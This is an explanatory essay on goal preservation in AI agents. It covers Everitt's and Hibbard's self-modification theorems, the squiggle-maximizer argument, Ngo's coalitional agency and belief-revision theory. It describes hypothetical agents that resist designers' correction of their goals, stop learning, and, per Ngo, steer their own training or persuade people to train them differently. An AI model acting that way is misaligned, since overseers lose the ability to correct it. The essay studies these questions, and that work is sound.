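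Protecting the first goal also has side effects. Some designers want an agent to start with a provisional utility function and refine it as it learns what people value. If the refinement counts as a change to the original function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a built-in habit of random exploration, because exploring at random lowers its expected utility, and it will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its goal.

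### How the theorem improves on Hibbard's

Four years earlier, Hibbard (2012) proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (Proposition 4). In each round, his agent chooses an action together with the program that will make the next choice. Hibbard assumed that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent switches programs only for a strict improvement. He proved that such an agent never switches. If some other program were strictly better now, it would have to be strictly better after at least one possible observation. But after that observation, the agent's own program picks the best available pair of action and next program, so no other program can do better.

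Hibbard's result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent modifies itself only when this is a strict improvement. When several options are equally good, the agent stays as it is because he stipulated that it would. His proposition therefore shows that there is an optimal policy that never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues want a guarantee that holds however the agent breaks ties, so they drop the stipulation and show that all optimal policies of a realistic agent make only harmless changes. They also point out that Hibbard's statement is true of ignorant agents, which cannot tell a harmless rewrite from a ruinous one. Such an agent will still be safe if it always settles ties by doing nothing, but few designers would want to rely on that.

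Hibbard noticed that his proposition might appear to stop an agent from ever improving its beliefs. He answers that an agent evaluates beliefs by looking back and goals by looking forward. It can't judge a better model of the world by looking forward, because its forecasts come from the model it already has, so its ordinary learning rule checks how well each model fits the observations so far. The agent can judge a new utility function only by predicting its consequences, which it has to value by its present goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an agent that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial, keeps its utility function for the same reason.

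### When an upgrade is worth the risk

Unlike an agent that already has an optimal policy, a limited agent may gain a lot by rewriting itself, and it may not know whether its goal will survive the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues leave this kind of uncertainty for later work, but the principle of judging by the current goal already gives an answer in a simple case.

Suppose the agent expects to achieve $V$ as it is. An upgrade would multiply what it can achieve by $k$, but its goal survives only with probability $p$. If the goal is lost, the successor achieves nothing that the agent now values. The agent should accept when

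$$p\cdot kV + (1-p)\cdot 0 > V, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad pk > 1$$

$V$ cancels, so the rule doesn't depend on how much the agent achieves. With $k = 3$, the break-even point is $p = 1/3$. At $p = 0.4$ the upgrade is worth $1.2V$, so the agent accepts it even though it will probably lose its goal. At $p = 0.3$ the upgrade is worth $0.9V$, so the agent turns down a tripling of its powers. The doctor in the first section was offered a drug with $k = 1.5$, so she needed her goal to survive with a probability of more than two thirds.

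The threshold for $p$ changes if a successor with a different goal would do harm or some good, as judged by the current goal, rather than achieve nothing. If it would do as much damage as the agent now does good, as a book lover turned book burner might, the condition for $k = 3$ becomes $3p - (1-p) > 1$, so $p$ has to be above one half. If the successor would still happen to achieve half of $V$, $p$ only has to be above one fifth.

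An agent that follows this rule may protect its goal very little. If it is offered ten such upgrades in a row, each with $k = 3$ and $p = 0.4$, it should accept every one for as long as its goal lasts, because each raises its expected achievement by a fifth. All ten together raise it about sixfold, but that average comes from a chance of about 1 in 9,500 that the goal survives every upgrade and the agent achieves 59,049 times as much. Someone who thinks that conserving goals matters in itself would presumably want an ideal agent to stop well before the tenth upgrade, whereas on the current-goal view it should continue as long as it still has its goal.

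A ceiling on utility limits this behavior. If the most an agent can achieve is 10, an agent that now expects 5 can at best double that, so it needs $p$ to exceed 0.5. An agent that expects 9 needs $p$ to exceed 0.9. Such agents become more protective of their goals as they approach the ceiling, because upgrades can improve their results less.

The agent also benefits from finding out more before it decides. Suppose a perfect test can reveal whether the goal will survive the upgrade with $k = 3$ and $p = 0.4$. With the test, the agent upgrades in the 40 percent of cases where that is safe and otherwise stays as it is, which is worth $0.4 \times 3V + 0.6 \times V = 1.8V$. Upgrading without the test is worth $1.2V$. The agent should therefore be willing to give up as much as $0.6V$ for the test, which supports Omohundro's guess that such agents would examine themselves closely before making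 changes.

### Agents that optimize imperfectly

Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to perfect maximizers. One might hope that an agent which is almost perfect would be almost as safe, but Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that it may not be. They keep the same model and allow the agent to fall short of the best achievable value by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$. After $t$ rounds of possible self-modification, the value it may be losing, as measured from that round onward, is up to

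$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The reason is discounting. In round 1, a loss of $\delta$ in round $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. An agent that tolerates errors of size $\varepsilon$ today may therefore tolerate a loss of up to $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ in round $t$, which grows exponentially with $t$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so the agent starts within a thousandth of the maximum of 10. By round 51 it may be losing almost 2 units, and by round 67 it may be losing everything. For instance, it could install a successor in round 1 that plays well for 66 rounds and is useless from then on, because the discounted loss is less than 0.01. The bound grows faster with heavier discounting, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ it reaches the maximum by round 9.

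The same agent would stay within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value if it could not rewrite itself. Self-modification allows one small error now to determine how the agent makes all its later decisions.

Slightly wrong knowledge does much less harm. Tětek and colleagues consider perfect optimizers whose utility function is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in each round. The loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.2 with the same numbers, and it is no larger in round 1,000 than in round 1. Similar fixed limits hold for agents with slightly wrong beliefs about their environment or the wrong discount factor. Such an agent still optimizes perfectly given its own goal, beliefs and discount factor, so Theorem 16 applies and the agent won't install a successor that is worse when judged by them. It therefore protects its slightly wrong goal as it would a correct one, which keeps the error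 the same size.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect optimizer will deteriorate. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. Whether the loss matters depends on why future rounds are discounted. If people care less about later rounds, they lose at most $\varepsilon$. If the designers added the discount factor only to make the calculations manageable, the agent may deteriorate in later rounds that they still care about.

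A separate constraint could help here, but its form matters. The agent would discount a penalty for changing its goal in round 67 just as it discounts the damage, so an ordinary penalty might not deter it. A hard constraint would not weaken with time, but it would help only if the agent could apply it without mistakes while making mistakes about everything else. Tětek and colleagues raise a related doubt about telling the agent how imperfect it is, because the agent would be prone to the same errors when reasoning about its imperfection.

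### How widely the argument applies

Omohundro and Bostrom make a claim about agents in general. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested such claims by supposing that an agent's desires are chosen at random, with a number for how much it wants each way the world could be, and asking which actions it would be more likely to choose than chance alone would suggest. Most of the supposedly universal aims, including survival, self-improvement and acquiring resources, failed the test. Desire preservation passed, as did biases towards leaving less to chance and towards options that allow more choices later.

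A small example shows how a bias towards keeping desires can arise. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between two outcomes, or change its desires and later choose between two different outcomes. Suppose also that the value it currently places on each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. If it keeps its desires, it gets the better of the first two outcomes, which is worth 2/3 on average. If it changes to desires unrelated to its present ones, it may end up with either of the second two, which is worth 1/2 on average. Keeping its desires is the better option for about 71 percent of randomly chosen desires. If both routes lead to the same two outcomes, the agent never does better by changing.

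Goal preservation is likely, but there are exceptions. In a simple one from Gallow, an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want to press the right one instead, and pressing the right one makes it want to press the left one again. Its best plan is to press the left button at once, even though it will lose its goal, because it can't press that button at all without changing.

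Gallow also warns that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because having it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying takes a lot of effort and usually fails. The same goes for protecting a goal. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of losing its goal, and with it everything it would have achieved, it should not spend 20 percent of its resources on removing that risk.

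Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a similar objection to the argument that AI systems will seek power over humanity. Like the case for goal preservation, that argument infers that an agent will pursue something because it would help the agent reach its goal. Thorstad argues that this does not follow, because agents have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, an agent that values honesty might refuse to deceive people even if deceiving them would keep its other values intact.

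This does not undermine Theorem 16, because the utility function there includes everything the agent cares about, and the agent loses nothing by declining a rewrite. It does count against the idea that an agent will protect its goal by any means available. Thorstad also mentions, but does not pursue, the possibility that AI systems are not well described as optimizing goals at all. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reads Gallow's work and an earlier Thorstad paper as showing that the case for power-seeking lacks support, which is weaker than showing that the conclusion is false.

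A more radical objection is that even a perfectly rational agent has no instrumental reason to keep its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, starts from the idea that an agent is irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons its goal no longer has it, so it is not failing in this way. One reader replied on the forum LessWrong that the agents to worry about are those that care about something as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. An agent that cares in this way also cares about what would happen after it stopped caring.

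The disagreement is partly about what it means to have a goal. In Everitt and colleagues' model, a utility function ranks whole histories, including the parts after the agent's goal has changed, and a realistic agent uses its current function to choose each rewrite. The theorem therefore holds for agents whose goals are about the world. An agent that cared about winning at chess only while it wanted to win would lose nothing by its own standard if it stopped wanting to, so it would keep the goal only if something besides the goal made it do so.

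## Goal preservation as a second demand beside simplicity

An agent can protect its goal only if it knows what the goal is. The agents in the previous section always know, because they have a fixed utility function that scores every possible history. Richard Ngo starts from agents more like people, with a loose collection of values expressed in concepts they are still revising. Keeping a goal exactly as it is can make such agents less capable.

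### Systematizing beliefs and values

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) starts with belief systematization, in which an agent recasts its old beliefs as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The agent has to balance simplicity against fit to the data. For example, physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behavior as the product of traits that help animals reproduce.

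In science, the need to fit the evidence limits how far a theory can be simplified. Value systematization simplifies values, which have no data to fit. Ngo gives the agent's existing values and goals a similar role to evidence, and calls the demand to preserve them conservatism.

Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with roughly the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare, a single value that covers many of the old ones. Like relativity, the new theory gives clear answers where earlier theories were ill-defined. It also overrides some of the intuitions it grew out of. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is merely useful, and start lying when that works better. Ngo thinks this is why utilitarianism attracts mainly people who care far more about simplicity than about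 conservatism. A gentler case is a child who loves winning games and grows up wanting to achieve something large. People hardly ever systematize their taste in food, so Ngo warns against assuming that AIs will treat all their values as philosophers treat morality.

One reader objected that an agent which values three things has no reason to replace them with a simpler fourth thing that generates them. At most, it would use the fourth as a shortcut and occasionally check that it still served the original three. Ngo answered that the original values are rarely definite enough for this. Before Darwin, people thought that organisms suit their surroundings, but this idea was mixed up with theology, and Darwin's theory changed the idea as well as explaining it. Moral rules can be just as unfinished. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people to one, but would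 not push somebody in front of it, and they also think that using a lever instead of one's hands makes no moral difference. Someone who keeps all three judgments has no answer in many new cases, and may have to give one up to adopt a principle that settles those cases.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI learns to value acquiring resources, and its developers then train it further in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money earns the same reward there, and if that value is simpler, the broader one may disappear. The two processes can reinforce each other. Suppose an agent has ten values that each take 10 bits to describe, and it merges nine of them into one value of 10 bits. The tenth value now takes up half of the total description instead of a tenth, so dropping it becomes the obvious next simplification.

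### The argument that ends in squiggles

In 2024 Ngo asked where this would lead if simplicity continued to prevail. Eliezer Yudkowsky had long warned of a "paperclip maximizer", by which he says he meant an AI that ends up with the goal of making tiny molecules of some arbitrary shape. He now prefers the name "squiggle maximizer", for an AI that would fill the universe with a small pattern of no value to anyone. Ngo tried to reconstruct the reasons for expecting such an AI, without claiming that he or Yudkowsky endorsed the resulting argument.

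His reconstruction starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to find and use patterns. An agent that recognizes a cat no longer has to store every pixel, so as agents become more intelligent, their representations of the world become more compressed.

Goals are representations too, and Ngo doubts that one can separate them cleanly from beliefs. Wanting something as a means is much like believing that it would serve an end, and wanting the end itself is much like believing that the end is good. Compression helps with goals for some of the same reasons it helps with beliefs. An agent with many conflicting goals and no way to settle the conflicts will act incoherently, and an agent that pursues its goals hard will keep running into borderline cases that its old categories don't cover.

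Ngo suggests that the simplest goals apply everywhere and can be scored piece by piece and added up, without considering how the pieces interact. "As many squiggles as possible anywhere within reach" is simpler than "as many squiggles as possible in this room", even though the second sounds more modest, because the second needs a definition of a room, with all its borderline cases. If goals drift towards simplicity, they would therefore come to resemble squiggle maximization.

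Training might not stop the drift. An AI that knows it is in training has a reason to behave well whatever its long-term goals, because good behavior earns trust. Its final goal then has little effect on its behavior, so rewards and penalties barely change the goal, while any pressure towards simplicity continues to act on it. Ngo sees a human parallel in the utilitarians who would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

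### Why Ngo replaced simplicity with systematicity

Ngo then considered objections and changed the first premise in response to one of them. Heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use, so people and language models, like the driver in the first section, store many facts they could in principle work out.

Suppose a park ranger who knows a lot about the local animals learns the theory of evolution. She could now forget many of her facts and rederive them when needed, but she has good reason to keep them, so she ends up storing more than before. Her knowledge is also better organized. She has categories such as "costly signaling" for behavior that used to puzzle her, and she can make better guesses about an animal that has just moved into the park.

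Ngo therefore replaced simplicity with systematicity, which he loosely defined as the extent to which an agent stores its representations in a hierarchy whose lower levels it could rederive from simple representations at the top. He compared a simple mind to a company with few employees, and a systematic mind to a company with few rival power blocs. He admitted he had no rigorous argument that intelligence makes minds more systematic.

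The revised argument allows an intelligent agent to have thousands of complicated subgoals, as long as something simple governs them. It leaves open whether the governing goal must become trivial. Ngo doubted that it must, mainly because the agent itself would object. A universe of squiggles is worthless by the agent's present values, so wherever it has a choice, it will resist becoming an agent that wants one, even if it must give up some intelligence and capability to do so. Human efforts to prevent the drift might fail against a sufficiently capable AI, but the agent's own resistance remains however intelligent it becomes. This objection led Ngo to his question about ideal agents.

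He called this an intuition and noted that it is mainly an argument against squiggles, since an AI that started out wanting power could protect that goal just as well. He had given two other reasons in 2023. The first was that artificial networks have more room and more data than human brains, so they may need to simplify less. The second was that even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, so "human flourishing" might not take much longer to express than a molecular pattern.

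### The medieval believer

Conserving goals completely doesn't work either. *Coalitional agency* describes a medieval believer whose highest goal is for their soul to reach heaven. The believer becomes much more intelligent and concludes that souls, heaven and hell do not exist.

If the goal stays exactly as it was, every course of action now scores the same in any world the former believer considers realistic. Only worlds in which the old theology is true can still affect a decision. Even if their total probability were one in a billion, an agent that cared about nothing else would arrange its whole life around them. To do this well, it would have to maintain a detailed theory of souls alongside a physics that does not include them. The theory would become more convoluted with each new discovery, so the goal would incur a severe systematicity penalty, in Ngo's terms.

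The sensible course is to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. So an agent that conserves its goals to some degree will still change them, and Ngo needs to explain how much they should change.

### Goals as members of a coalition

His answer is to let the goals bargain. Coalitional agency, as he presented it in 2024, rests on three assumptions.

Ngo's first assumption is that an agent's goals behave like subagents, which understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. People still dispute whether whole AI systems have this kind of awareness, so ascribing it to their parts is even more speculative. Ngo replies that inner conflict in humans is hard to describe without this assumption. He finds it plausible for large subagents, such as an entire worldview, and less plausible the smaller they are.

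The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its other goals more systematic, and the ordinary goals bargain with it over how they will develop. But gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts these goals without their consent. Ngo expects AIs to gain some control over this eventually, perhaps by choosing or writing their own training data, steering the updates by exploring or thinking in particular ways, or persuading people to train them differently.

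Finally, he assumes that outside incentives do not dominate the agent's behavior, although they do affect the bargaining. A subagent that shares human values might gain influence because it could easily warn people about the others, even if it never does.

An agent of this kind changes its goals, but its final goals depend heavily on its initial ones. A crude goal can keep its influence after competing goals have become far more sophisticated, if it gained that influence early enough. The squiggle maximizer is a limiting case in which the systematizing goal has unlimited bargaining power.

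In a comment, Ngo added that the decision theorist Scott Garrabrant had convinced him that "conservatism" mixed up two ideas: an obligation to respect the interests of agents that already exist, and an assumption that large agents grow by merging smaller ones rather than by creating new parts from the top down. Ngo said he mainly meant the obligation, which makes conservatism more like a duty to whoever held a goal than a limit on how far the goal may move.

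### A bargain that breaks the independence axiom

Under assumptions that look reasonable, a standard theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that an agent formed by combining several others must maximize a weighted average of their utilities. Ngo thinks this is too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to the amount they get. The combined agent would either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent about who gets it, in which case a tiny incentive could lead it to give one of them everything. A coin toss would be fairer, but an agent that maximizes expected utility never prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results.

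The independence axiom forbids this. If an agent prefers A to B, it should also prefer "C with probability $p$, otherwise A" to "C with probability $p$, otherwise B", because the two gambles differ only in whether they offer A or B. Garrabrant rejects the axiom, using the example of a married couple deciding where to live. The following values fit his example.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
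|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Bob | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The couple choose the city with the highest product of their expected values, a bargaining rule from John Nash that favors balance as well as a high total. If only Boston and Atlanta are available, Boston scores 3 × 6 = 18 and Atlanta scores 5 × 2 = 10, so they choose Boston.

Now Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job in California, where they will move if he gets it, and they need a fallback in case he doesn't. With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 3 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, for a product of 27.6. With Atlanta, Alice expects 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 and Bob expects 8.4, for a product of 28.56. They choose Atlanta because its product is higher. The fallback favors Alice because Bob already expects so much from the likely move to California.

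No single utility function over the three cities can produce both choices, because the chance of California is the same under either plan. A couple who added their values would choose Boston both times, by 9 to 7 and then by 12.2 to 11.8.

Garrabrant's couple can violate the axiom without letting other people exploit them. Once the job has fallen through, somebody could offer to let them switch to Boston for a small fee. A couple who judged the matter afresh would pay it, but Garrabrant's couple refuse because they made the plan with this case in mind. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that agents can drop the axiom without becoming exploitable, and links this to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it was in.

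One of Garrabrant's readers proposed keeping the axiom and describing the outcomes in more detail, so that "Atlanta after losing the job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" get different values. An ordinary utility function can then represent the couple's choices, but how much they value living in a city will depend on what might have happened instead. Another reader pointed out that Bob could take Boston and compensate Alice. Garrabrant replied that he chose such a large decision because adequate compensation might not be possible.

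### Agreements between earlier and later selves

The bargain works only if Bob keeps his side once the job is gone. In an agent that changes its mind, an old goal is in Alice's position and a newer one is in Bob's, and often nobody outside can enforce the agreement. If the medieval believer had promised to spend every morning praying no matter what they came to think, the unbeliever they later became would have strong reasons to stop.

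Decision theorists argue that when agents can predict one another, a party keeps its promise because the other would not have made the deal if it had expected the promise to be broken. But an agent's earlier self is usually too limited to predict what a much more intelligent successor will do, so this reasoning doesn't apply.

Ngo hopes that symmetry between an agent's past and future selves can give it a reason to keep its goals. An agent that breaks its past self's commitments can hardly expect its future self to honor the ones it makes now. All its versions gain from a habit of loyalty, and he thinks many agents might settle on one. Loyalty may also require only a small share of an agent's resources, since a later self with a thousand times as much could give an old goal twice what it ever had by using 0.2 percent of the total.

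However, symmetry seems to support less than Ngo needs. An agent could break only promises that rested on factual errors, as the believer's did, and be content for its successors to do the same. Ngo acknowledges that the pressure to defect is greatest when the earlier self was badly mistaken, and he made finding out whether a stable habit of loyalty exists a central aim of his research.

More recently, Ngo has treated goal preservation as something developers could use. In *Aligning to Virtues* he proposes giving AIs virtues such as honesty and kindness, partly because virtues may be easier to keep. An agent that cares only about consequences can justify a white lie more easily than one committed to honesty. Ngo expects that AIs that start out virtuous would more easily keep their values if someone trained them to do harm. He concedes that virtues leave an AI more discretion, which makes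 it harder to tell whether alignment has worked.

### The search for a scale-free theory

In 2025 Ngo restated the program as a search for a "scale-free" theory of agency that would apply equally to part of a mind, a person, a company and a country. He wants to combine expected-utility theory with active inference, a theory from neuroscience. Expected-utility theory describes how separate agents compete and bargain, but it treats goals and beliefs as separate. Active inference treats a goal as a prediction so rigid that the agent changes the world to fit it instead of changing the prediction. On this view, resistance to revision is part of what makes something a goal. Ngo objects that active inference does not describe the goals inside one agent as competing with each other.

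Ngo's subagents can't foresee every decision, so they bargain over how to make decisions. He looks for procedures in which each subagent does best by acting honestly, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. He suggests a prediction market for beliefs, an auction for control over actions, and a vote on values in which each subagent's favorite wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. A subagent with 10 percent of the votes would keep a one-in-ten chance of deciding, however clever the others became. Ngo conjectures that expected-utility maximizers who bargained over procedures would often arrive at something like this, but he describes the work as vague and tentative. The survey *Math for AI safety* (September 2026) still presents utility maximization and active prediction as two separate views of agency.

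Part of the idea now has a mathematical form. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each subagent by a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favors. The combined agent multiplies these distributions together:

$$P(o) \propto \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ add up to 1. A subagent scores an outcome by the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, and it benefits from joining if its expected score rises:

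$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_i] > \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

For example, two subagents with equal weights might share a favorite outcome but differ on the second best.

| Outcome | First subagent | Second subagent | Multiplied | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared favorite | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| First subagent's second choice | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Second subagent's second choice | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

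Alone, each subagent has an expected score of −0.36. Multiplying their distributions raises both scores to −0.32, because the result puts less probability on each subagent's second choice and more on their shared favorite. A plain average lowers both scores to −0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off. The same is true of multiplying when two subagents disagree about only two possible outcomes, but with three or more outcomes, multiplying can make every member better off.

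Other results are less encouraging for preserving old goals. Some sets of subagents are incompatible, so at least one of them loses whatever weights are used. A subagent that is itself a coalition can also gain by joining a larger coalition while one of its own members loses. Protecting a goal at one level therefore does not guarantee protection for the goals that make it up, which is a difficulty for a theory meant to hold at every level.

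An agent's parts can also change while its overall behavior stays stable. Suppose trainers strengthen a benevolent subagent while keeping the combined distribution close to what it was. If they strengthen it enough relative to the permitted change, either some subagent that leans the same way loses weight or one that leans the opposite way gains it.

This model describes a single moment and takes the weights as given, so it does not cover bargaining over the weights or promises to a future self. It also does not reward simplicity. Related work has not yet settled when a group counts as an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) finds that the answer can depend on the notion of rationality applied to the group, and that almost anything would count as an agent if every utility function were allowed.

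### The missing exchange rate

With beliefs, the simplicity prior sets a fixed price of one bit of length for each doubling of the probability of the data. The agent favors the hypothesis $\nu$ with the lowest value of

$$K(\nu) - \log_2 \nu(\text{data})$$

The obvious counterpart for an agent that may replace its goal $G$ with a new goal $G'$ is to minimize

$$K(G') + \lambda\, D(G, G')$$

where $D$ and $\lambda$ play the same parts as in the first section's penalty, with $\lambda$ now counted in bits. Ngo has not proposed this formula, and neither $D$ nor $\lambda$ has an agreed definition.

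The choice of $\lambda$ can determine whether an agent keeps its values. Suppose its present values take 100 bits to describe, and a simpler principle takes 20 bits but reverses four of its firm judgments. If $\lambda$ is 10 bits per reversed judgment, the principle's total is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60 bits and the agent adopts it, but at 25 bits the total is 20 + 4 × 25 = 120 and the agent keeps its old values. Bayes' rule fixes the corresponding weight for beliefs, but nothing comparable fixes $\lambda$ for values.

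Even the first term is uncertain, because it depends on the agent's ontology. Ngo also points out that a simple value may need complicated strategies. A utilitarian, for example, has to work out the effects of every rule that other people just follow. Ngo doubts that the distance between a network's old and new weights would work as $D$, because systematization could preserve most goals while changing which of them are ends and which are means.

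If the goals do bargain, $\lambda$ would vary with the strength of the old goals at the time, and would therefore depend on the bargaining rule, which Ngo has left open. He has suggested looking for the rule among existing bargaining solutions, or deriving it from a new axiom that would replace independence.

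## Measuring how little a goal has changed

The formula at the end of the previous section needs a distance $D$ between an old goal and a new one. Logicians have studied a similar problem for beliefs since the 1980s. When someone learns that one of their beliefs is false and wants to change the others as little as possible, they need a way to tell a small change from a large one.

### Revising a set of beliefs

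Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory in 1985, and it goes by their initials, AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences $B$ that includes everything that follows logically from them. Expansion, written $B+p$, adds a sentence $p$ and its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, $B\div p$, removes $p$ along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, $B*p$, adds $p$ and keeps the set consistent. To revise, the agent stops believing the opposite of $p$ and then adds $p$:

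$$B*p=(B\div\neg p)+p$$

AGM sets out postulates that any rational revision should satisfy. The new set must contain $p$, and it must be consistent unless $p$ contradicts itself. Two postulates limit the size of the change. The agent must not gain beliefs that go beyond what $B$ and $p$ jointly imply, and if $p$ is compatible with $B$, it must not lose any beliefs. The corresponding postulate for contraction, called recovery, requires that an agent that removes $p$ and then adds it back regain everything it believed before.

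Recovery is the most disputed postulate. Suppose a man reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later he learns from a reliable source that she had a child. According to recovery, he should now believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although his only source for this was the novel.

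The postulates don't determine which beliefs to give up. Gärdenfors proposed that an agent rank its beliefs by entrenchment, or how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and give up the least entrenched first. Laws of nature would usually rank above single facts because they explain more. Contraction by entrenchment satisfies the basic postulates and two more about giving up conjunctions. Conversely, every contraction that satisfies all of these postulates corresponds to some entrenchment ranking.

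### A revision by hand

A tourist believes that today is Monday ($m$) and that the museum is closed on Mondays ($m\to\neg o$, where $o$ means the museum is open today), so she believes it is closed today. Then she sees visitors inside and accepts $o$. She has to stop believing $\neg o$, so she can't keep both $m$ and $m\to\neg o$.

In entrenchment-based contraction, she keeps a belief $q$ only if "closed or $q$" is more entrenched than "closed":

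$$\neg o<(\neg o\vee q)$$

Suppose the rule is more entrenched than her belief that the museum is closed today. She keeps the rule, which passes the test because "closed, or closed if it is Monday" is logically equivalent to the rule itself. Her belief that today is Monday fails the test, so she gives it up. "Closed" is equivalent to the conjunction of the rule and "closed or Monday", and a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Since the rule is more entrenched than "closed", the less entrenched part must be "closed or Monday", which therefore ranks no higher than "closed". When she adds $o$, the rule and $o$ together imply that today is not Monday.

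Two other results are also logically possible. If "closed or Monday" were the more entrenched part, she would keep the date and conclude that the museum had made an exception. If the two parts were equally entrenched, she would give up both the date and the rule.

If she gave up as few beliefs as possible, she would end up with an opinion on everything. In every possible world that fits her original beliefs, it is Monday and the museum is closed. To stop ruling out that the museum is open, she has to admit at least one world in which it is, and she loses the fewest beliefs if she admits exactly one. But a single possible world settles every question, including whether it is raining in Lima. Once she adds $o$, that world is the only one left, so seeing people in the museum would leave her with a firm opinion about the weather in Lima. AGM avoids this by letting her admit several equally good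 worlds, which means giving up more beliefs than the bare minimum.

AGM also requires the agent to accept whatever it is told, which is strange for an agent that wants to protect something. Later theories drop this requirement. Makinson's "screened revision" uses a hard constraint, under which the agent never gives up its core beliefs and rejects any new sentence that contradicts them. "Semi-revision" is closer to a penalty, because the agent accepts a sentence that conflicts with its beliefs only if the sentence has more epistemic value than the beliefs it would displace.

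### The smallest change in probability

Most beliefs come in degrees, and evidence often makes something more likely without making it certain. *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1983) describes a radio listener who is about to hear a Shakespeare recording by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. Suppose she gives each actor a probability of 0.5, and gives *Hamlet* a probability of 0.6 if the actor is Olivier and 0.2 if he is Gielgud, so the overall probability of *Hamlet* is 0.4. She then hears a voice that sounds like Olivier's and raises the probability that it is him to 0.8.

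Bayes' rule doesn't directly apply, because she has not learned for certain that it is Olivier. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule. If the possibilities $E_i$ exclude one another and cover every case, and the agent gives them new probabilities $P^*(E_i)$, then for any event $A$

$$P^*(A)=\sum_i P(A\mid E_i)\,P^*(E_i)$$

The new probability of *Hamlet* is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. If she were certain that the reader was Olivier, it would be 0.6, as Bayes' rule gives.

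Jeffrey's rule also makes the smallest change that fits the new information, if Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the change. The divergence of new probabilities $Q$ from old probabilities $P$ is

$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

and it splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i Q(E_i)\log_2\frac{Q(E_i)}{P(E_i)}\;+\;\sum_i Q(E_i)\,D_{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid E_i)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid E_i)\big)$$

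The voice fixes the left-hand part at about 0.28 bits. The right-hand part is zero only if the listener leaves her probabilities for the play given each reader unchanged, as Jeffrey's rule requires. If she also raised the probability of *Hamlet* given Olivier to 0.8, the total would be about 0.38 bits. If an agent becomes certain of an event $E$, its probabilities change by at least $\log_2(1/P(E))$ bits, which is 3 bits for an event with a prior probability of 1/8.

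*Updating Probabilities* presents minimizing this divergence as a method that covers ordinary conditioning, Jeffrey's rule and other kinds of information. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the method wherever conditioning is unambiguous. Developers use the same divergence to keep an AI system's policy close to an older one.

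*Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) objects that minimizing the divergence ignores the reason for using Jeffrey's rule. The listener should use the rule because she judges that, once she knows who the reader is, she can learn nothing more about the play from the voice. If the recording also crackles like a disc from the 1930s, that judgment may be wrong, and the smallest change to her beliefs is then too small. It also argues that a natural generalization of Jeffrey's rule does not always minimize the divergence.

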